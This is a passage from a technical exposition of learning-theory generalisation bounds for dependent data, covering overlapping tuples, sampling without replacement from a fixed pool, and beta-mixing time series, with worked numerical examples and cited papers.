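$$\text{maximise }\sum_i a_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad a_i\ge0\ \text{ and }\sum_{i:\,v\in T_i}a_i\le1\ \text{ for every point }v.$$

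Standard software solves such programs efficiently, particularly when each point belongs to few tuples. By contrast, Wang and colleagues note that finding the largest set of disjoint tuples is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for every list.

Adding up the constraints for all $N$ points counts every weight $t$ times, so $A$ cannot exceed $N/t$. If each point belongs to the same number of tuples, equal weights already reach this limit, so unequal weights help only when some points appear more often than others. When all points appear equally often, the only gain over blocks comes from not rounding $N/t$ down to an integer. With all pairs of five points, the effective sample size for a fixed function is 2.5 instead of the 2 from blocks, and with all groups of ten from 19 points it is 1.9 instead of 1.

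### When more data makes the guarantee worse

Suppose 100 tuples are disjoint from all others, and another 100 share one point but are otherwise disjoint. With equal weights, $\chi_f=100$ and the effective sample size is $200/100=2$. Adding one more tuple that contains the shared point reduces the effective sample size to $201/101\approx1.99$. Wang and colleagues describe this as a failure of monotonicity, because extra data should not weaken a guarantee.

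The linear program gives each disjoint tuple a weight of 1 and divides a total weight of 1 among the overlapping ones. The effective sample size is 101, and adding another overlapping tuple does not change it.

The table compares these guarantees with the actual precision of the equally weighted average in the worst case, when the shared point alone determines the losses on its tuples. All entries are effective sample sizes.

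| Disjoint tuples | Tuples sharing a point | Equal weights, $M/\chi_f$ | Equal weights, uneven cover | Equal weights, worst-case variance | Matching weights |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 100 | 2.00 | 3.36 | 3.96 | 101 |
| 100 | 101 | 1.99 | 3.34 | 3.92 | 101 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 101 | 2,576 | 5,100 | 10,001 |

The variance column shows that the drop reflects a real loss of precision, not just a defect of the bound. If the overlapping tuples are copies of one another, an extra copy gives more weight to the same random value and so increases the variance of the average.

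Matching weights guard against this worst case but can waste data in easier ones. Suppose every tuple is a pair of coins and the loss is their product. The 100 products that share a coin are then independent of one another, and the equally weighted average is as precise as one over 200 independent pairs. With matching weights, the average is only as precise as one over 102 independent pairs, because the 100 overlapping pairs together count for little more than one. The weights depend only on the pattern of overlap, so they stay the same even when the overlap is harmless, as it is for this loss.

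### Matching weights for a whole function class

The inequality for matching weights covers a single function. For a finite class, we can add up the failure probabilities, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ every function satisfies

$$L(f)\le\hat L_a(f)+B\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{2A}}.$$

For infinite classes, Wang and colleagues use covering numbers, which count the functions needed to approximate the class to a given accuracy. Their theorem for squared loss has a large constant. If prediction errors are at most 1 and the target accuracy is 0.1, the exponent is $-A/30{,}000$, so $A$ must exceed 30,000 times the logarithm of the covering number before the theorem guarantees anything.

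Neither argument uses random signs. Matching weights lead to a Rademacher bound if the weighted average is an average over sets of disjoint tuples, as in the example with 100 disjoint and 100 overlapping tuples. Adding one of the overlapping tuples to the 100 disjoint ones gives a set of 101 disjoint tuples. There are 100 such sets, and the average over them is exactly $\hat L_a(f)$. The block argument then gives a complexity term of $2\,\mathrm{Rad}_{101}(\mathcal F)$ and a confidence term with 101 in place of $n$.

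It does not work for every list. Symmetrising within sets of disjoint tuples gives an effective sample size of at most the size of the largest such set. In the ring of five pairs, the largest set contains 2 pairs, while the matching weights are $1/2$ each and add up to 2.5. In a projective plane, no two tuples are disjoint, so the effective sample size is only 1. The advantage of matching weights over disjoint sets holds for single functions and for bounds based on counting functions, but does not automatically extend to Rademacher complexity.

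### The choice of tuples must ignore the values

Both methods take the list of tuples as given, which is valid only if the values of the points did not influence it. In *Learning from networked examples in a k-partite graph*, Wang, Ramon and Guo (2017) allow any choice of which points to combine, provided it is independent of the points' features and the target values. They also assume that each tuple's target value is drawn independently given the features of its points.

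They use film ratings to show how the condition can fail. Cinema visitors choose films they expect to like, whereas contest organisers can assign films to jurors at random. Suppose half the public gives every comedy 10 and every horror film 2, and the other half does the reverse. If the two kinds of film are equally common, random assignment gives an average rating of 6, but visitors who choose for themselves give an average of 10. The difference remains even if no person or film appears twice in the data. Hard-negative mining violates the condition in the same way.

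The graph and the linear program cannot reveal such a problem, because they use only the pattern of shared points. Detecting it requires knowing how the list was constructed.

### Several comparisons from one source

Overlap often comes from turning one observation into many comparisons. Joshi, Partalas and colleagues (2017), in *Aggressive Sampling for Multi-class to Binary Reduction with Applications to Text Classification*, do this for collections with up to 100,000 classes. They compare each document's true class with each of the $C-1$ other classes and train a single model to recognise the better match. All comparisons for one document depend on each other, but different documents are independent. The comparisons can therefore be covered by $C-1$ sets, each containing one comparison from every document, so $\chi_f=C-1$ and the effective sample size is the number of documents. In their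 small illustration, four documents and four classes give 12 comparisons but an effective sample size of four.

To save computation, they then draw only $\kappa$ of the other classes for each document. The confidence term in their theorem still contains $C-1$, although each document contributes only $\kappa$ comparisons and the graph of the drawn comparisons has $\chi_f=\kappa$. With 10,000 classes and 100 drawn per document, this makes the term ten times larger than necessary.

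### Human preference data

Developers of language models often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer. In a common procedure, a person ranks $K$ answers to the same prompt, which yields $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons. If the prompts are independent, the dependency graph consists of one fully connected group per prompt. So $\chi_f=K(K-1)/2$, and the effective sample size is the number of prompts.

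With 10,000 prompts, four answers per prompt give 60,000 comparisons and nine give 360,000, but both datasets count as 10,000 independent examples. The 95 per cent confidence term for the share of comparisons the model gets wrong is 0.012 for both. Counting all 360,000 comparisons as independent would give 0.002.

If half the prompts have four answers and half have nine, there are 210,000 comparisons. With equal weights, $\chi_f=36$ and the effective sample size falls to 5,833, because the prompts with more answers dominate the average. Dividing each comparison's weight by the number of comparisons from its prompt restores the effective sample size to 10,000. This is the same as averaging within each prompt first.

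OpenAI encountered this kind of overlap in 2022 when it trained the language model InstructGPT on human rankings. Labellers ranked between four and nine answers per prompt. When OpenAI shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfit in a single pass. Processing all comparisons from one prompt together as a single unit removed the overfitting and improved accuracy on held-out data. It also reduced computation, because the model had to process each answer only once.

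Grouping helped because it changed the optimisation, not the effective sample size. Each answer appears in $K-1$ comparisons, so with nine answers, one pass over shuffled data can use the same answer for eight separate updates. Shuffling changes the order of the comparisons but not their average loss, so a uniform bound is the same for both procedures. Overlap therefore causes two problems here, an overstated sample size and repeated training on the same text, and grouping solves only the second.

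The number of prompts is a cautious count. Suppose the losses on two comparisons have a correlation of 0.3 if they share an answer and 0.1 if they share only the prompt. With nine answers, each comparison shares an answer with 14 others and only the prompt with 21. The variance of the average over all 36 is then

$$\frac{1+14\times0.3+21\times0.1}{36}=0.20$$

times that of a single comparison, so each prompt is worth about five independent comparisons. The general bound cannot use this because another function in the class might depend on the prompt alone.

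Redefining the population risk can also change the effective sample size. If we want a guarantee only for new answers to the same prompts, we can hold the prompts fixed. Nine independent answers per prompt then allow four disjoint comparisons, which raises the effective sample size from 10,000 to 40,000. But each comparison must be judged separately. A ranking does not meet this requirement because it forces the comparisons to be consistent with each other. Four answers have 24 possible rankings, whereas separate judgements of their six pairs have 64 possible outcomes.

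Labellers can create overlap too. If 40 people rank all the answers and the guarantee must cover new labellers, comparisons by the same person are dependent. No independent set can then contain more than 40 comparisons, so the effective sample size is at most 40, however many prompts there are. Holding the labellers fixed restores the effective sample size to 10,000, but the guarantee then covers only the preferences of those 40 people.

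## Points drawn without replacement from a fixed pool

The target of a guarantee is often a finite group, such as 40 particular labellers. As another example, an archive may hold a million photographs, buy labels for 10,000 chosen at random, and train a model to label the rest. This is transductive learning, in which the learner already has the test points but not their labels.

Let the pool contain $N$ fixed items. A random draw without replacement puts $m$ of them in the training set and leaves $u=N-m$ unseen. Let $L_N(f)$, $\hat L_m(f)$ and $L_u(f)$ be the average loss of $f$ over the pool, the training set and the unseen items, respectively. Only the draw is random, so the results hold without any assumption about where the pool came from.

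### The swap fails on the safe side

The ghost sample is a second draw of $m$ items from the same pool. Exchanging one item with its ghost can put the same item into the sample twice, which cannot happen when drawing without replacement. For example, if each sample contains all four coins from a pool with two showing $+1$ and two showing $-1$, the real and ghost averages are both 0, but after random exchanges they differ with probability $7/16$.

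With overlapping pairs, random signs removed positive covariances and made the bound too small. When points are drawn without replacement, the covariances are negative, because drawing a high value lowers the average of those left in the pool. Random signs remove these negative covariances, which makes the sample average more variable.

Hoeffding turned this idea into a theorem in 1963. If $X_1,\dots,X_m$ are draws without replacement from a list of numbers and $Y_1,\dots,Y_m$ are independent draws from the same list, then for every continuous convex function $\varphi$,

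$$\mathbb E\,\varphi\Bigl(\sum_i X_i\Bigr)\le\mathbb E\,\varphi\Bigl(\sum_i Y_i\Bigr).$$

The case of two draws shows why. We draw two different items, keep both with probability $1-1/N$, and otherwise toss a fair coin to choose one and count it twice. The result has the same distribution as two independent draws, and its expected sum, given the original items, is the sum of those items. By Jensen's inequality, the expectation of any convex function of the sum is therefore no larger without replacement than with it. The same argument works for larger samples, with a more complicated random pattern of repeats.

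A supremum over a function class is convex too. Tolstikhin, Blanchard and Kloft (2014), in *Localized Complexities for Transductive Learning*, use this to extend the comparison to the largest gap:

$$\mathbb E\sup_f\bigl(L_N(f)-\hat L_m(f)\bigr)\le2\,\mathrm{Rad}_m(\mathcal F),$$

where $\mathrm{Rad}_m(\mathcal F)$ is the complexity for $m$ independent draws from the pool. The exponential function is also convex, so the confidence term carries over and the whole standard bound holds for the pool average with $n=m$.

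The Rademacher bound for draws without replacement can be loose. Suppose a pool of 1,000 coins has 500 showing $+1$ and 500 showing $-1$, the training set contains 900 of them drawn at random, and the class consists of the functions $x$ and $-x$. The expected largest gap between a function's average over the pool and its average over the training set is 0.0084, but the bound is 0.053, about six times as large. Symmetrisation accounts for a factor of two, and the comparison with independent draws accounts for the remaining factor of about three.

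The expected suprema for sampling with and without replacement are close when the sample is a small part of the pool. Yang (2026), in *Even Sharper Bounds for Transductive Learning and Its Applications*, replaces each repeated item in an independent sample with a fresh one and counts the replacements. For functions with pool mean zero and values between $-1$ and $1$, the two suprema differ in expectation by at most $(m-1)/N$, where $m$ is the sample size and $N$ is the pool size. For 100 items from a million, that is about 0.0001.

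### Serfling's correction

Serfling (1974) sharpened the deviation bound to reflect the share of the pool that has been drawn. For one fixed function with values in an interval of length $B$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$L_N(f)-\hat L_m(f)\le B\sqrt{\Bigl(1-\frac{m-1}N\Bigr)\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

For 900 items drawn from a pool of 1,000, the new factor is $\sqrt{1-899/1000}=0.318$, so the permitted deviation is about 32% of its value for 900 independent draws. Matching this guarantee with independent draws would take about 8,900 of them, so the effective sample size is larger than the pool.

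The proof follows the draws in order. Each item is drawn from those that remain, so when earlier draws run above the pool's average, the expected value of the next one falls below it. Later draws therefore cancel part of every earlier error. After all $m$ draws, the error from draw $k$ has weight $(N-m)/(N-k)$. In the example, this weight rises from 0.1 for the first draw to 1 for the last, and the squared weights add up to about 90 instead of 900.

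Serfling's factor, $1-(m-1)/N$, does not quite reach zero when the sample is the whole pool. Bardenet and Maillard (2013), in *Concentration inequalities for sampling without replacement*, apply the argument in reverse, starting from the full pool, and obtain $(1-m/N)(1+1/m)$, which gives a tighter bound when the sample exceeds half the pool. They also give versions that use the pool's variance. Ai, Kuželka and Pelekis (2025), in *Concentration inequalities for the sum in sampling without replacement*, use the pool's mean absolute deviation instead, but their bound on the tail probability cannot fall below $2mu/(N(N-1))$. For a sample of 900 from a pool of 1,000, this minimum is 0.18, so the bound cannot give a 95 per cent guarantee.

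A uniform bound needs the same correction for the largest gap in a class. McDiarmid's inequality does not apply, because the gap depends on a random split and not on independent variables. El-Yaniv and Pechyony (2009), in *Transductive Rademacher Complexity and its Applications*, replace it with an inequality for functions of a split. The exchange they consider trades one training item for one unseen item, which leaves both parts the right size. This changes the largest pool gap by at most $B/m$, and their inequality gives a confidence term of almost exactly

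$$B\sqrt{\frac uN\cdot\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

For the 900 coins and $\delta=0.05$, the term falls from 0.082 to 0.026 and the full bound from 0.135 to 0.079. The complexity term, which this correction does not change, makes up most of the remaining bound.

### From the pool to its unseen part

A model that does well on the pool may owe this to the training items. Since $N L_N(f)=m\hat L_m(f)+uL_u(f)$, the gap on the unseen part is a multiple of the pool gap:

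$$L_u(f)-\hat L_m(f)=\frac Nu\bigl(L_N(f)-\hat L_m(f)\bigr)=\frac Nm\bigl(L_u(f)-L_N(f)\bigr).$$

With 100 unseen coins the multiple is ten. The expected gap is 0.084, and the first equality gives a bound of $10\times0.053=0.53$. The second equality gives a tighter bound. The unseen part is also a random sample from the pool, so Hoeffding's comparison applies to it too and gives $(N/m)\times2\,\mathrm{Rad}_u(\mathcal F)=0.18$. In general, it is better to apply the comparison to the smaller part, which gives a bound that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{\min(m,u)}$. This bound stays large when $u$ is small because the average over a few unseen items is hard to predict, however large the training set is.

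### Signs that can be zero

El-Yaniv and Pechyony designed a complexity for the split itself. Their transductive Rademacher complexity is

$$\mathrm{TRC}(\mathcal F)=\Bigl(\frac1m+\frac1u\Bigr)\mathbb E\sup_f\sum_{i=1}^N\sigma_i f(z_i),$$

where $z_1,\dots,z_N$ are the items of the pool and each independent sign $\sigma_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with probability $mu/N^2$ each, and otherwise 0.

The zeros come from the ghost sample, which is now a second random split of the same pool. If an item is in the training set in both splits, or unseen in both, its contributions cancel. If it is in the training set in only one split, they add up to plus or minus $(1/m+1/u)$ times its loss. On average, 82 per cent of the signs are zero with $m=900$ training items and $u=100$ unseen ones, and 50 per cent are zero when $m=u$.

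Independent signs let the sizes of the two parts vary, although the real sizes are fixed, and the bound has an extra term to pay for this. For losses between 0 and $B$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f\in\mathcal F$ satisfies

$$L_u(f)\le\hat L_m(f)+\mathrm{TRC}(\mathcal F)+5.05\,B\Bigl(\frac1m+\frac1u\Bigr)\sqrt{\min(m,u)}+B\sqrt{\frac S2\Bigl(\frac1m+\frac1u\Bigr)\log\frac1\delta},$$

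where $S$ is close to 1 for large samples. The third term is a serious handicap. For losses between 0 and 1 and equal halves, it does not fall to 0.05 until the pool has more than 81,000 items.

### Comparing random halves of the sample

Tolstikhin, Zhivotovskiy and Blanchard (2015), in *Permutational Rademacher Complexity*, keep the sizes fixed. They divide the training sample at random into a set $S$ of $k$ items and the remaining $m-k$, and measure how far apart one function can make the two averages:

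$$\mathrm{PRC}_{m,k}(\mathcal F)=\mathbb E_S\sup_f\left(\frac1k\sum_{i\in S}f(z_i)-\frac1{m-k}\sum_{i\notin S}f(z_i)\right).$$

With $k=m/2$, this is twice the ordinary complexity of the observed sample, except that exactly half the signs are positive. When $m=u$ and $m$ is even, it matches the expected gap up to constants:

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\,\mathrm{PRC}_{m,m/2}(\mathcal F)\le\mathbb E\sup_f\bigl(L_u(f)-\hat L_m(f)\bigr)\le\mathbb E\,\mathrm{PRC}_{m,m/2}(\mathcal F).$$

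The upper bound has a short proof that does not exchange single items. We pick a random half of the training set and a random half of the unseen part. Each half has the same expected average as the part it came from, so by Jensen's inequality the expected largest gap between the halves is at least as large as the one between the full parts. Together, the two halves are a random sample of $m$ items cut randomly in two, so the expected largest gap between them is the complexity by definition.

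The resulting bound for losses between 0 and $B$ is

$$L_u(f)\le\hat L_m(f)+\mathbb E\,\mathrm{PRC}_{m,m/2}(\mathcal F)+B\,\frac{\sqrt{2N\log(1/\delta)}}{N-1/2}.$$

Replacing the expectation with the value on the observed sample doubles the last term and changes $\delta$ to $\delta/2$. The table compares the bounds at the 95 per cent level for the pool of 1,000 coins split into equal halves, where the true expected gap is 0.050.

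| Method | Complexity term | Extra term | Confidence term | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Comparison with independent draws | 0.143 | 0 | 0.155 | 0.298 |
| Transductive complexity | 0.071 | 0.451 | 0.155 | 0.677 |
| Permutational complexity | 0.071 | 0 | 0.155 | 0.226 |

Permutational complexity is the better choice for a numerical guarantee when the training labels are available. It also ignores differences that cannot cause a gap. For example, if a class contains only the constant losses 0 and 1, the gap is zero for every split and the permutational complexity is also zero, but the complexity computed with independent signs is positive.

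The 2015 paper covers only equal halves, but the proof of the upper inequality works whenever $k\le u$. With 900 training coins and 100 unseen ones, setting $k=100$ means comparing a random 100 of the training coins with the other 800. This gives 0.085, close to the true value of 0.084.

Transductive complexity is more convenient for analysing a particular kind of model. The contraction lemma holds for its signs, so one can bound the complexity of the losses in terms of the complexity of the predictions, and compute the latter from the unlabelled pool before collecting any labels. El-Yaniv and Pechyony do this for several algorithms that spread labels along a graph of similar points.

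The 2015 paper compares these complexities, but its lower bound on the permutational complexity adds $2B/\sqrt N$ instead of subtracting it. A class containing a single constant function is a counterexample to the bound as printed. The paper also states that, for $\delta=0.01$, the terms other than complexity in the transductive bound are 13 times those in its own bound, but its formulas give a ratio of about six.

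### Faster rates near the best function

These bounds normally shrink no faster than $1/\sqrt{\min(m,u)}$. Local complexity can improve the rate by measuring only functions whose losses are close to those of the best function. This requires a condition similar to the low-noise condition for ranking. Over the pool, the mean squared difference between a function's loss and the best function's loss must be at most a constant times the mean difference.

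Tolstikhin and colleagues proved the first such bounds for transductive learning in 2014, with factors of $N/u$ and $N/m$ that are large for unequal splits. Yang's first result avoided these factors but required one part to be much larger than the square of the other. *Improved Generalization Bounds for Transductive Learning by Transductive Local Complexity* (2023) removed that restriction but added a logarithmic factor to the confidence term.

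Yang's 2026 paper removes the logarithm too. Let $\hat f$ minimise the training loss. With probability at least $1-3e^{-x}$, its loss on the unseen part exceeds the lowest possible in the class by at most

$$C\left(r_1+r_2+\frac x{\min(m,u)}\right).$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are each a distance $r$ at which the complexity of the functions within distance $r$ equals $r$. The proof analyses a random walk that repeatedly swaps a training item for an unseen one. If some classifier in a class of VC dimension $V$ labels the whole pool correctly and $u\ge m\ge V$, the error on the unseen part is of order $V\log(em/V)/m$, which is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible.

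The general result is informative only for large pools because of its constants. For losses between 0 and 1, the confidence term alone exceeds 1 at the 95 per cent level unless both parts have more than about 7,300 items.

### Gradient methods that shuffle the data

Stochastic gradient descent usually passes through a shuffled dataset, which is sampling without replacement, but most of its theory assumes independent draws. *Without-Replacement Sampling for Stochastic Gradient Methods* (Shamir, 2016) uses transductive complexity to extend some of this theory to sampling without replacement.

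After $s-1$ steps, the model depends on the items already used, and the next item comes from the rest. The expected difference between the model's average loss over the dataset and its loss on the next item is therefore

$$\frac{s-1}N\,\mathbb E\bigl[\text{average loss on unused items}-\text{average loss on used items}\bigr]$$

with the sign reversed, because the next item is harder than the dataset as a whole if the model has fitted the used ones. The difference between two random parts of a fixed pool is exactly what transductive complexity bounds. For convex Lipschitz losses of linear models with bounded weights, Shamir finds that $T$ steps bring the expected excess loss down to order $1/\sqrt T$, for any $T$ up to one full pass. Independent draws give the same rate up to constants. The excess is over the lowest average loss on the dataset, so the result concerns optimisation and says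 nothing about new data.

### A list of tuples as the pool

The pool can be any fixed list, so its items can be tuples that share points. If training draws $M$ tuples without replacement from a list of $\Lambda$ tuples, the results above bound the selection error, and the confidence term is about $\sqrt{1-M/\Lambda}$ times its value for draws with replacement. This reduction is negligible for 10,000 pairs drawn from the 50 million that 10,000 points can form. It is useful when training uses a large share of the list, such as 54,000 of 60,000 human comparisons.

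The points error remains, even if training uses every tuple on the list.

The same caution applies to a test set made by splitting a list of tuples. If each part gets half of the 100 pairs that copy one toss, the training and test averages always agree. The permutational complexity is 0, which is correct for the unseen pairs, but the largest gap to the population risk is still 1.

### Points split before the tuples are formed

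Splitting the points before forming tuples ensures that the training and test tuples have no points in common. Let $U_{\mathrm{train}}(f)$ and $U_{\mathrm{test}}(f)$ be the average losses over all tuples within each part. These are U-statistics, so Hoeffding's comparison for sums does not apply to them directly.

The argument with random halves still gives the upper inequality for tuples if we split the training points in two, form all tuples within each half and compare the averages. It works because the average over all tuples in a random subset has the same expectation as the average over all tuples in the full part, provided that the subset has at least $t$ points. The lower inequality does not carry over, because rejoining the halves creates tuples with points from both. The upper argument also covers test tuples that combine new points with training points, provided that the complexity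 is defined by comparing the corresponding mixed tuples. Such test tuples arise when a face-recognition system matches a new photograph against known ones.

The confidence term comes from El-Yaniv and Pechyony's inequality, which applies to any function of the split that does not depend on the order of the points within each part. Swapping one training point for one unseen point changes $U_{\mathrm{test}}(f)-U_{\mathrm{train}}(f)$ by at most $tB(1/m+1/u)$, so the confidence term is $t$ times the one for single points.

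None of this bounds the population risk unless the pool is a sample from the population. If the pool's $N$ points are i.i.d., so are the $m$ training points, and the block bound applies with $q=\lfloor m/t\rfloor$. Serfling's correction then does not apply. For example, the average of 900 coins drawn from a pool of 1,000 fair coins, each scored $\pm 1$, has variance $1/900$ around the population mean. The pool contributes $1/1{,}000$ of that variance, and the choice of 900 coins from the pool contributes only $1/9{,}000$.

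## Points that depend on one another over time

All the methods so far rely on independence, either between the points or in a random draw from a fixed pool, and a time series has neither. Electricity demand at noon depends on demand at eleven, so two pairs of hourly readings can be dependent even if they share no reading. A dependency graph does not help, because it would connect every reading to every other and leave an effective sample size of 1. If the dependence fades as readings get further apart, proofs can use distance in time instead.

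A sticky coin is an example of dependence over time. At each step, we toss a fair coin again with probability 0.18 (exactly $1-e^{-1/5}$) and otherwise leave it as it is. Each value is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, but neighbouring values usually agree. The average of 10,000 successive values has about ten times the variance of an average of 10,000 independent tosses, so this average is about as precise as one from 1,000 independent tosses.

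### Beta-mixing

A series is stationary if the joint distribution of any stretch does not depend on when the stretch begins. For such a series, the beta-mixing coefficient at distance $a$ is

$$\beta(a)=\mathbb E\Bigl[\sup_A\bigl|\Pr(A\mid\dots,Z_{-1},Z_0)-\Pr(A)\bigr|\Bigr],$$

where $A$ ranges over all events that depend only on $Z_a,Z_{a+1},\dots$. In words, $\beta(a)$ is the largest change that knowing the past makes to the probability of any event at least $a$ steps ahead, averaged over possible pasts. The series is beta-mixing if $\beta(a)$ tends to zero. The sticky coin goes $a$ steps without a new toss with probability $e^{-a/5}$, which gives $\beta(a)=\tfrac12e^{-a/5}$.

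The condition limiting dependence over time has to cover everything that enters the loss. *Finite-Sample Theory for Fitted Q-Iteration When Actions Are Functions* (2026) imposes it on people's complete records of states, actions and rewards. A person's habits can keep their actions dependent on one another after the dependence between their states has weakened.

### Yu's blocks

The standard method comes from Yu's *Rates of Convergence for Empirical Processes of Stationary Mixing Sequences* (1994). It uses blocks, which here are stretches of consecutive points.

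1. Cut the series into $2\mu$ blocks of $a$ points each, so that $N=2a\mu$.
2. Keep every second block. Any two of the remaining blocks have at least $a$ points between them.
3. Replace these blocks with independent ones that have the same distribution inside each block. This changes the probability of any event by at most $(\mu-1)\beta(a)$, because each block after the first has to lose its link to the past.
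4. Exchange whole blocks with ghost blocks, which is legitimate now that the blocks are independent. Each block gets one random sign.

Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2008), in *Rademacher Complexity Bounds for Non-I.I.D. Processes*, turned this into a Rademacher bound that uses the whole series. The largest gap for all the data is at most the average of the largest gaps for the odd and the even blocks, so it can exceed a given level only if one of those two does. Each half pays the coupling cost once. Jensen's inequality then reduces each block to a single point, which leaves the complexity of $\mu$ independent points. For losses in an interval of length $B$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f\in\mathcal F$ satisfies

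$$L(f)\le\hat L_N(f)+2\,\mathrm{Rad}_\mu(\mathcal F)+B\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta')}{2\mu}},\qquad\delta'=\delta-2(\mu-1)\beta(a).$$

The paper's formula has no factor of 2 in front of the complexity because its definition of complexity already includes that factor. A second version of the bound uses the complexity of an observed subsample with one point per block. This version triples the last term, replaces $\log(2/\delta')$ with $\log(4/\delta')$ and doubles the coupling penalty.

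Suppose $N=10{,}000$, $a=50$ and $\beta(a)=e^{-a/5}$. The series has 200 blocks, 100 in each half. Since $\beta(50)=0.000045$, the coupling term is $99\times0.000045=0.0045$ for one half and 0.0090 for both. The table gives results for other block lengths when losses are between 0 and 1.

| Block length | Blocks per half | Coupling cost, both halves | 95 per cent confidence term |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
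| 25 | 200 | 2.68 | no guarantee |
| 40 | 125 | 0.083 | no guarantee |
| 50 | 100 | 0.0090 | 0.139 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.0000002 | 0.192 |

With 10,000 independent points, the confidence term would be 0.012. Slower mixing requires longer blocks. If $\beta(a)=1/a^2$, blocks of 50 are too short, and blocks of 100 give a coupling term of 0.0098. For losses that may be unbounded, with $\beta(a)\le a^{-\zeta}$ and $\zeta>4$, *Concentration Inequalities for Suprema of Empirical Processes with Dependent Data* (2025) obtains an effective sample size of $N^{(\zeta-4)/(\zeta+2)}$. Even with $\zeta=10$, 10,000 points have an effective sample size of only 100.

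Thinning the series gives a better guarantee than the theorem for the whole series. Keeping only every 50th point leaves 200 points, which can be coupled with independent ones so that the two sets differ with probability at most $199\,\beta(50)=0.0090$. The standard bound with $n=200$ then has a confidence term of 0.089. *TeamTR* (2026), on fine-tuning teams of language models, similarly recommends that when prompt groups come from one long stream, only groups that are far enough apart should be kept and counted. But thinning discards information. For the sticky coin, the 200 remaining values are equivalent to about 200 independent ones, compared with 1,000 for the full series.

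### Tuples from a mixing series

If a tuple is a window of $w$ consecutive points, each window can be treated as a single point. *QuaRK* (2026), which learns from time series with a quantum system, leaves a gap of $g$ points between windows and derives the windows' mixing coefficients from those of the series. The coefficient for neighbouring windows is at most $\beta(g)$, and the block method then applies.

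If the population risk is defined for two independent points, averaging over all pairs, as in a U-statistic, gives a biased estimate because pairs of nearby points have the wrong joint distribution. Overlap alone does not cause this bias. For 100 sticky coins, the average of $xx'$ over all pairs has expectation 0.086, while the product of two independent coins has expectation 0.

Both repairs extend to this case. After thinning, the 200 points are close to independent, so one can train on all 19,900 pairs and apply the bound for U-statistics with $q=100$. To use more of the data, one can form every pair whose points lie in two different odd blocks, do the same for the even blocks, and average the two results. This leaves out all pairs within a block or between neighbouring blocks. Once the blocks are independent, Hoeffding's representation applies to them as if they were points, so the effective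 sample size is $\lfloor\mu/t\rfloor$, or 50 in the example. The coupling term is still 0.0090.

For large samples, Arcones and Yu (1994), in *Central limit theorems for empirical and U-processes of stationary mixing sequences*, treat whole classes of U-statistics.

### When the mixing rate is unknown

The bound requires a value for $\beta(a)$, which can rarely be obtained from the data. *Estimating $\beta$-mixing coefficients* (2011) noted that researchers never tested their mixing assumptions, and gave the first method for estimating the coefficients from a single series. Theory does not provide the value either, even for standard models. *Estimating beta-mixing coefficients via histograms* (2011) notes that the coefficients of ARMA processes, which predict each value from recent values and shocks, are known to be of order $\rho^a$ for some $\rho<1$, but that $\rho$ itself is unknown.

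Later estimators converge under weaker conditions. *Inferring the mixing properties of an ergodic process* (2021) estimates beta-mixing coefficients without assuming that the series mixes, and *Strongly Consistent Estimation of the Extended $\ell_1$-Sum of $\phi$-Mixing Coefficients* (2026) estimates sums of coefficients for $\phi$-mixing, a stricter condition. However, convergence as the series grows does not bound the error at $N=10{,}000$. *An Empirical Bernstein Inequality for Dependent Data in Hilbert Spaces and Applications* (2025) states that when the process is unknown, users set the coefficients "largely based on plausibility".

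A wrong guess about the mixing coefficient can invalidate the guarantee. If the true coefficient is $e^{-a/20}$ instead of $e^{-a/5}$, the coupling term for blocks of 50 is 16 instead of 0.009. Blocks of 200 would be long enough, but they would leave only 25 blocks in each half, which would raise the confidence term from 0.139 to 0.273.

Strong dependence may not be visible in the observed series. Suppose a series has two regimes and switches between them with probability 1 in 100,000 at each step. Within each regime the values are independent coin flips, with mean $0.5$ in one and $-0.5$ in the other. About 90 per cent of records with 10,000 points contain no switch and look like independent data. The population mean is 0, but the average of such a record is close to $0.5$ or $-0.5$, and the true $\beta(50)$ is close to one half. *Conditional Flow Matching for Transport Between Markov Processes*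 (2026) uses the same idea to prove a lower bound. A short trajectory of a slowly mixing chain may never visit the region where two candidate models differ, so no estimator can reliably tell them apart from it.

The problem is much easier when the data consist of several independent series. *Finite-Sample Theory for Fitted Q-Iteration When Actions Are Functions* points out that if each person's entire record forms one block, the coupling error is zero, however slowly the records mix. The effective sample size is then the number of people.

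### When the sample size need not shrink

Under the block bound, 10,000 sticky coins count as only 100 examples, although their average is as precise as that of 1,000 independent coins. The bound is this loose because it uses only the range of a block's average, which is $-1$ to 1 however strongly the coins depend on one another. The variance does change with the dependence. For an average over 50 coins, it is 1 if the coins are copies, 0.18 if they are sticky and 0.02 if they are independent.

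Bernstein's inequality uses the variance. Ziemann, Tu and colleagues (2024) show in *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory* that applying Bernstein's inequality to blocks loses nothing in the leading term at moderate confidence levels if the data are independent. Hoeffding's inequality would count each block as one example even then. The variance has to control all functions in the class at once, which is difficult if a function can be near zero on average but very large in rare cases.

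Their theorem avoids this difficulty for square loss. Let $f_*$ be the best predictor in the class and $\hat f$ the one with the lowest training loss. They require the class either to be convex or to contain the true regression function, and they require functions with a small mean square to have small higher moments too. For a class with $d$ parameters and a sufficiently long series,

$$\mathbb E_X\bigl|\hat f(X)-f_*(X)\bigr|^2\le c\,V\,\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}N,$$

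where $X$ is a fresh input and $V$ measures how much the prediction errors of $f_*$ vary together with the functions in the class. The block length does not appear. Dependence that really increases the variance still counts through $V$, so a series with sticky errors may be worth $N/10$ examples, but not merely one per block.

The theorem, however, requires a minimum sample size, called the burn-in. For linear regression with bounded inputs and errors that the inputs cannot predict, the burn-in grows with the square of the block length. With blocks of 50, ten parameters and $\delta=0.05$, it is at least 32,000 points times an unspecified constant. The theorem therefore does not cover the running example with 10,000 points unless that constant is below about one third.

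Ziemann and Tu's earlier *Learning with little mixing* (2022) reached a similar conclusion under the stronger assumption that the class contains the true regression function. It also uses hypercontractivity, a condition that bounds a function's average fourth power by a power of its average square. *Physics-informed learning under mixing* (2025) builds on the same condition for models that incorporate physical knowledge.

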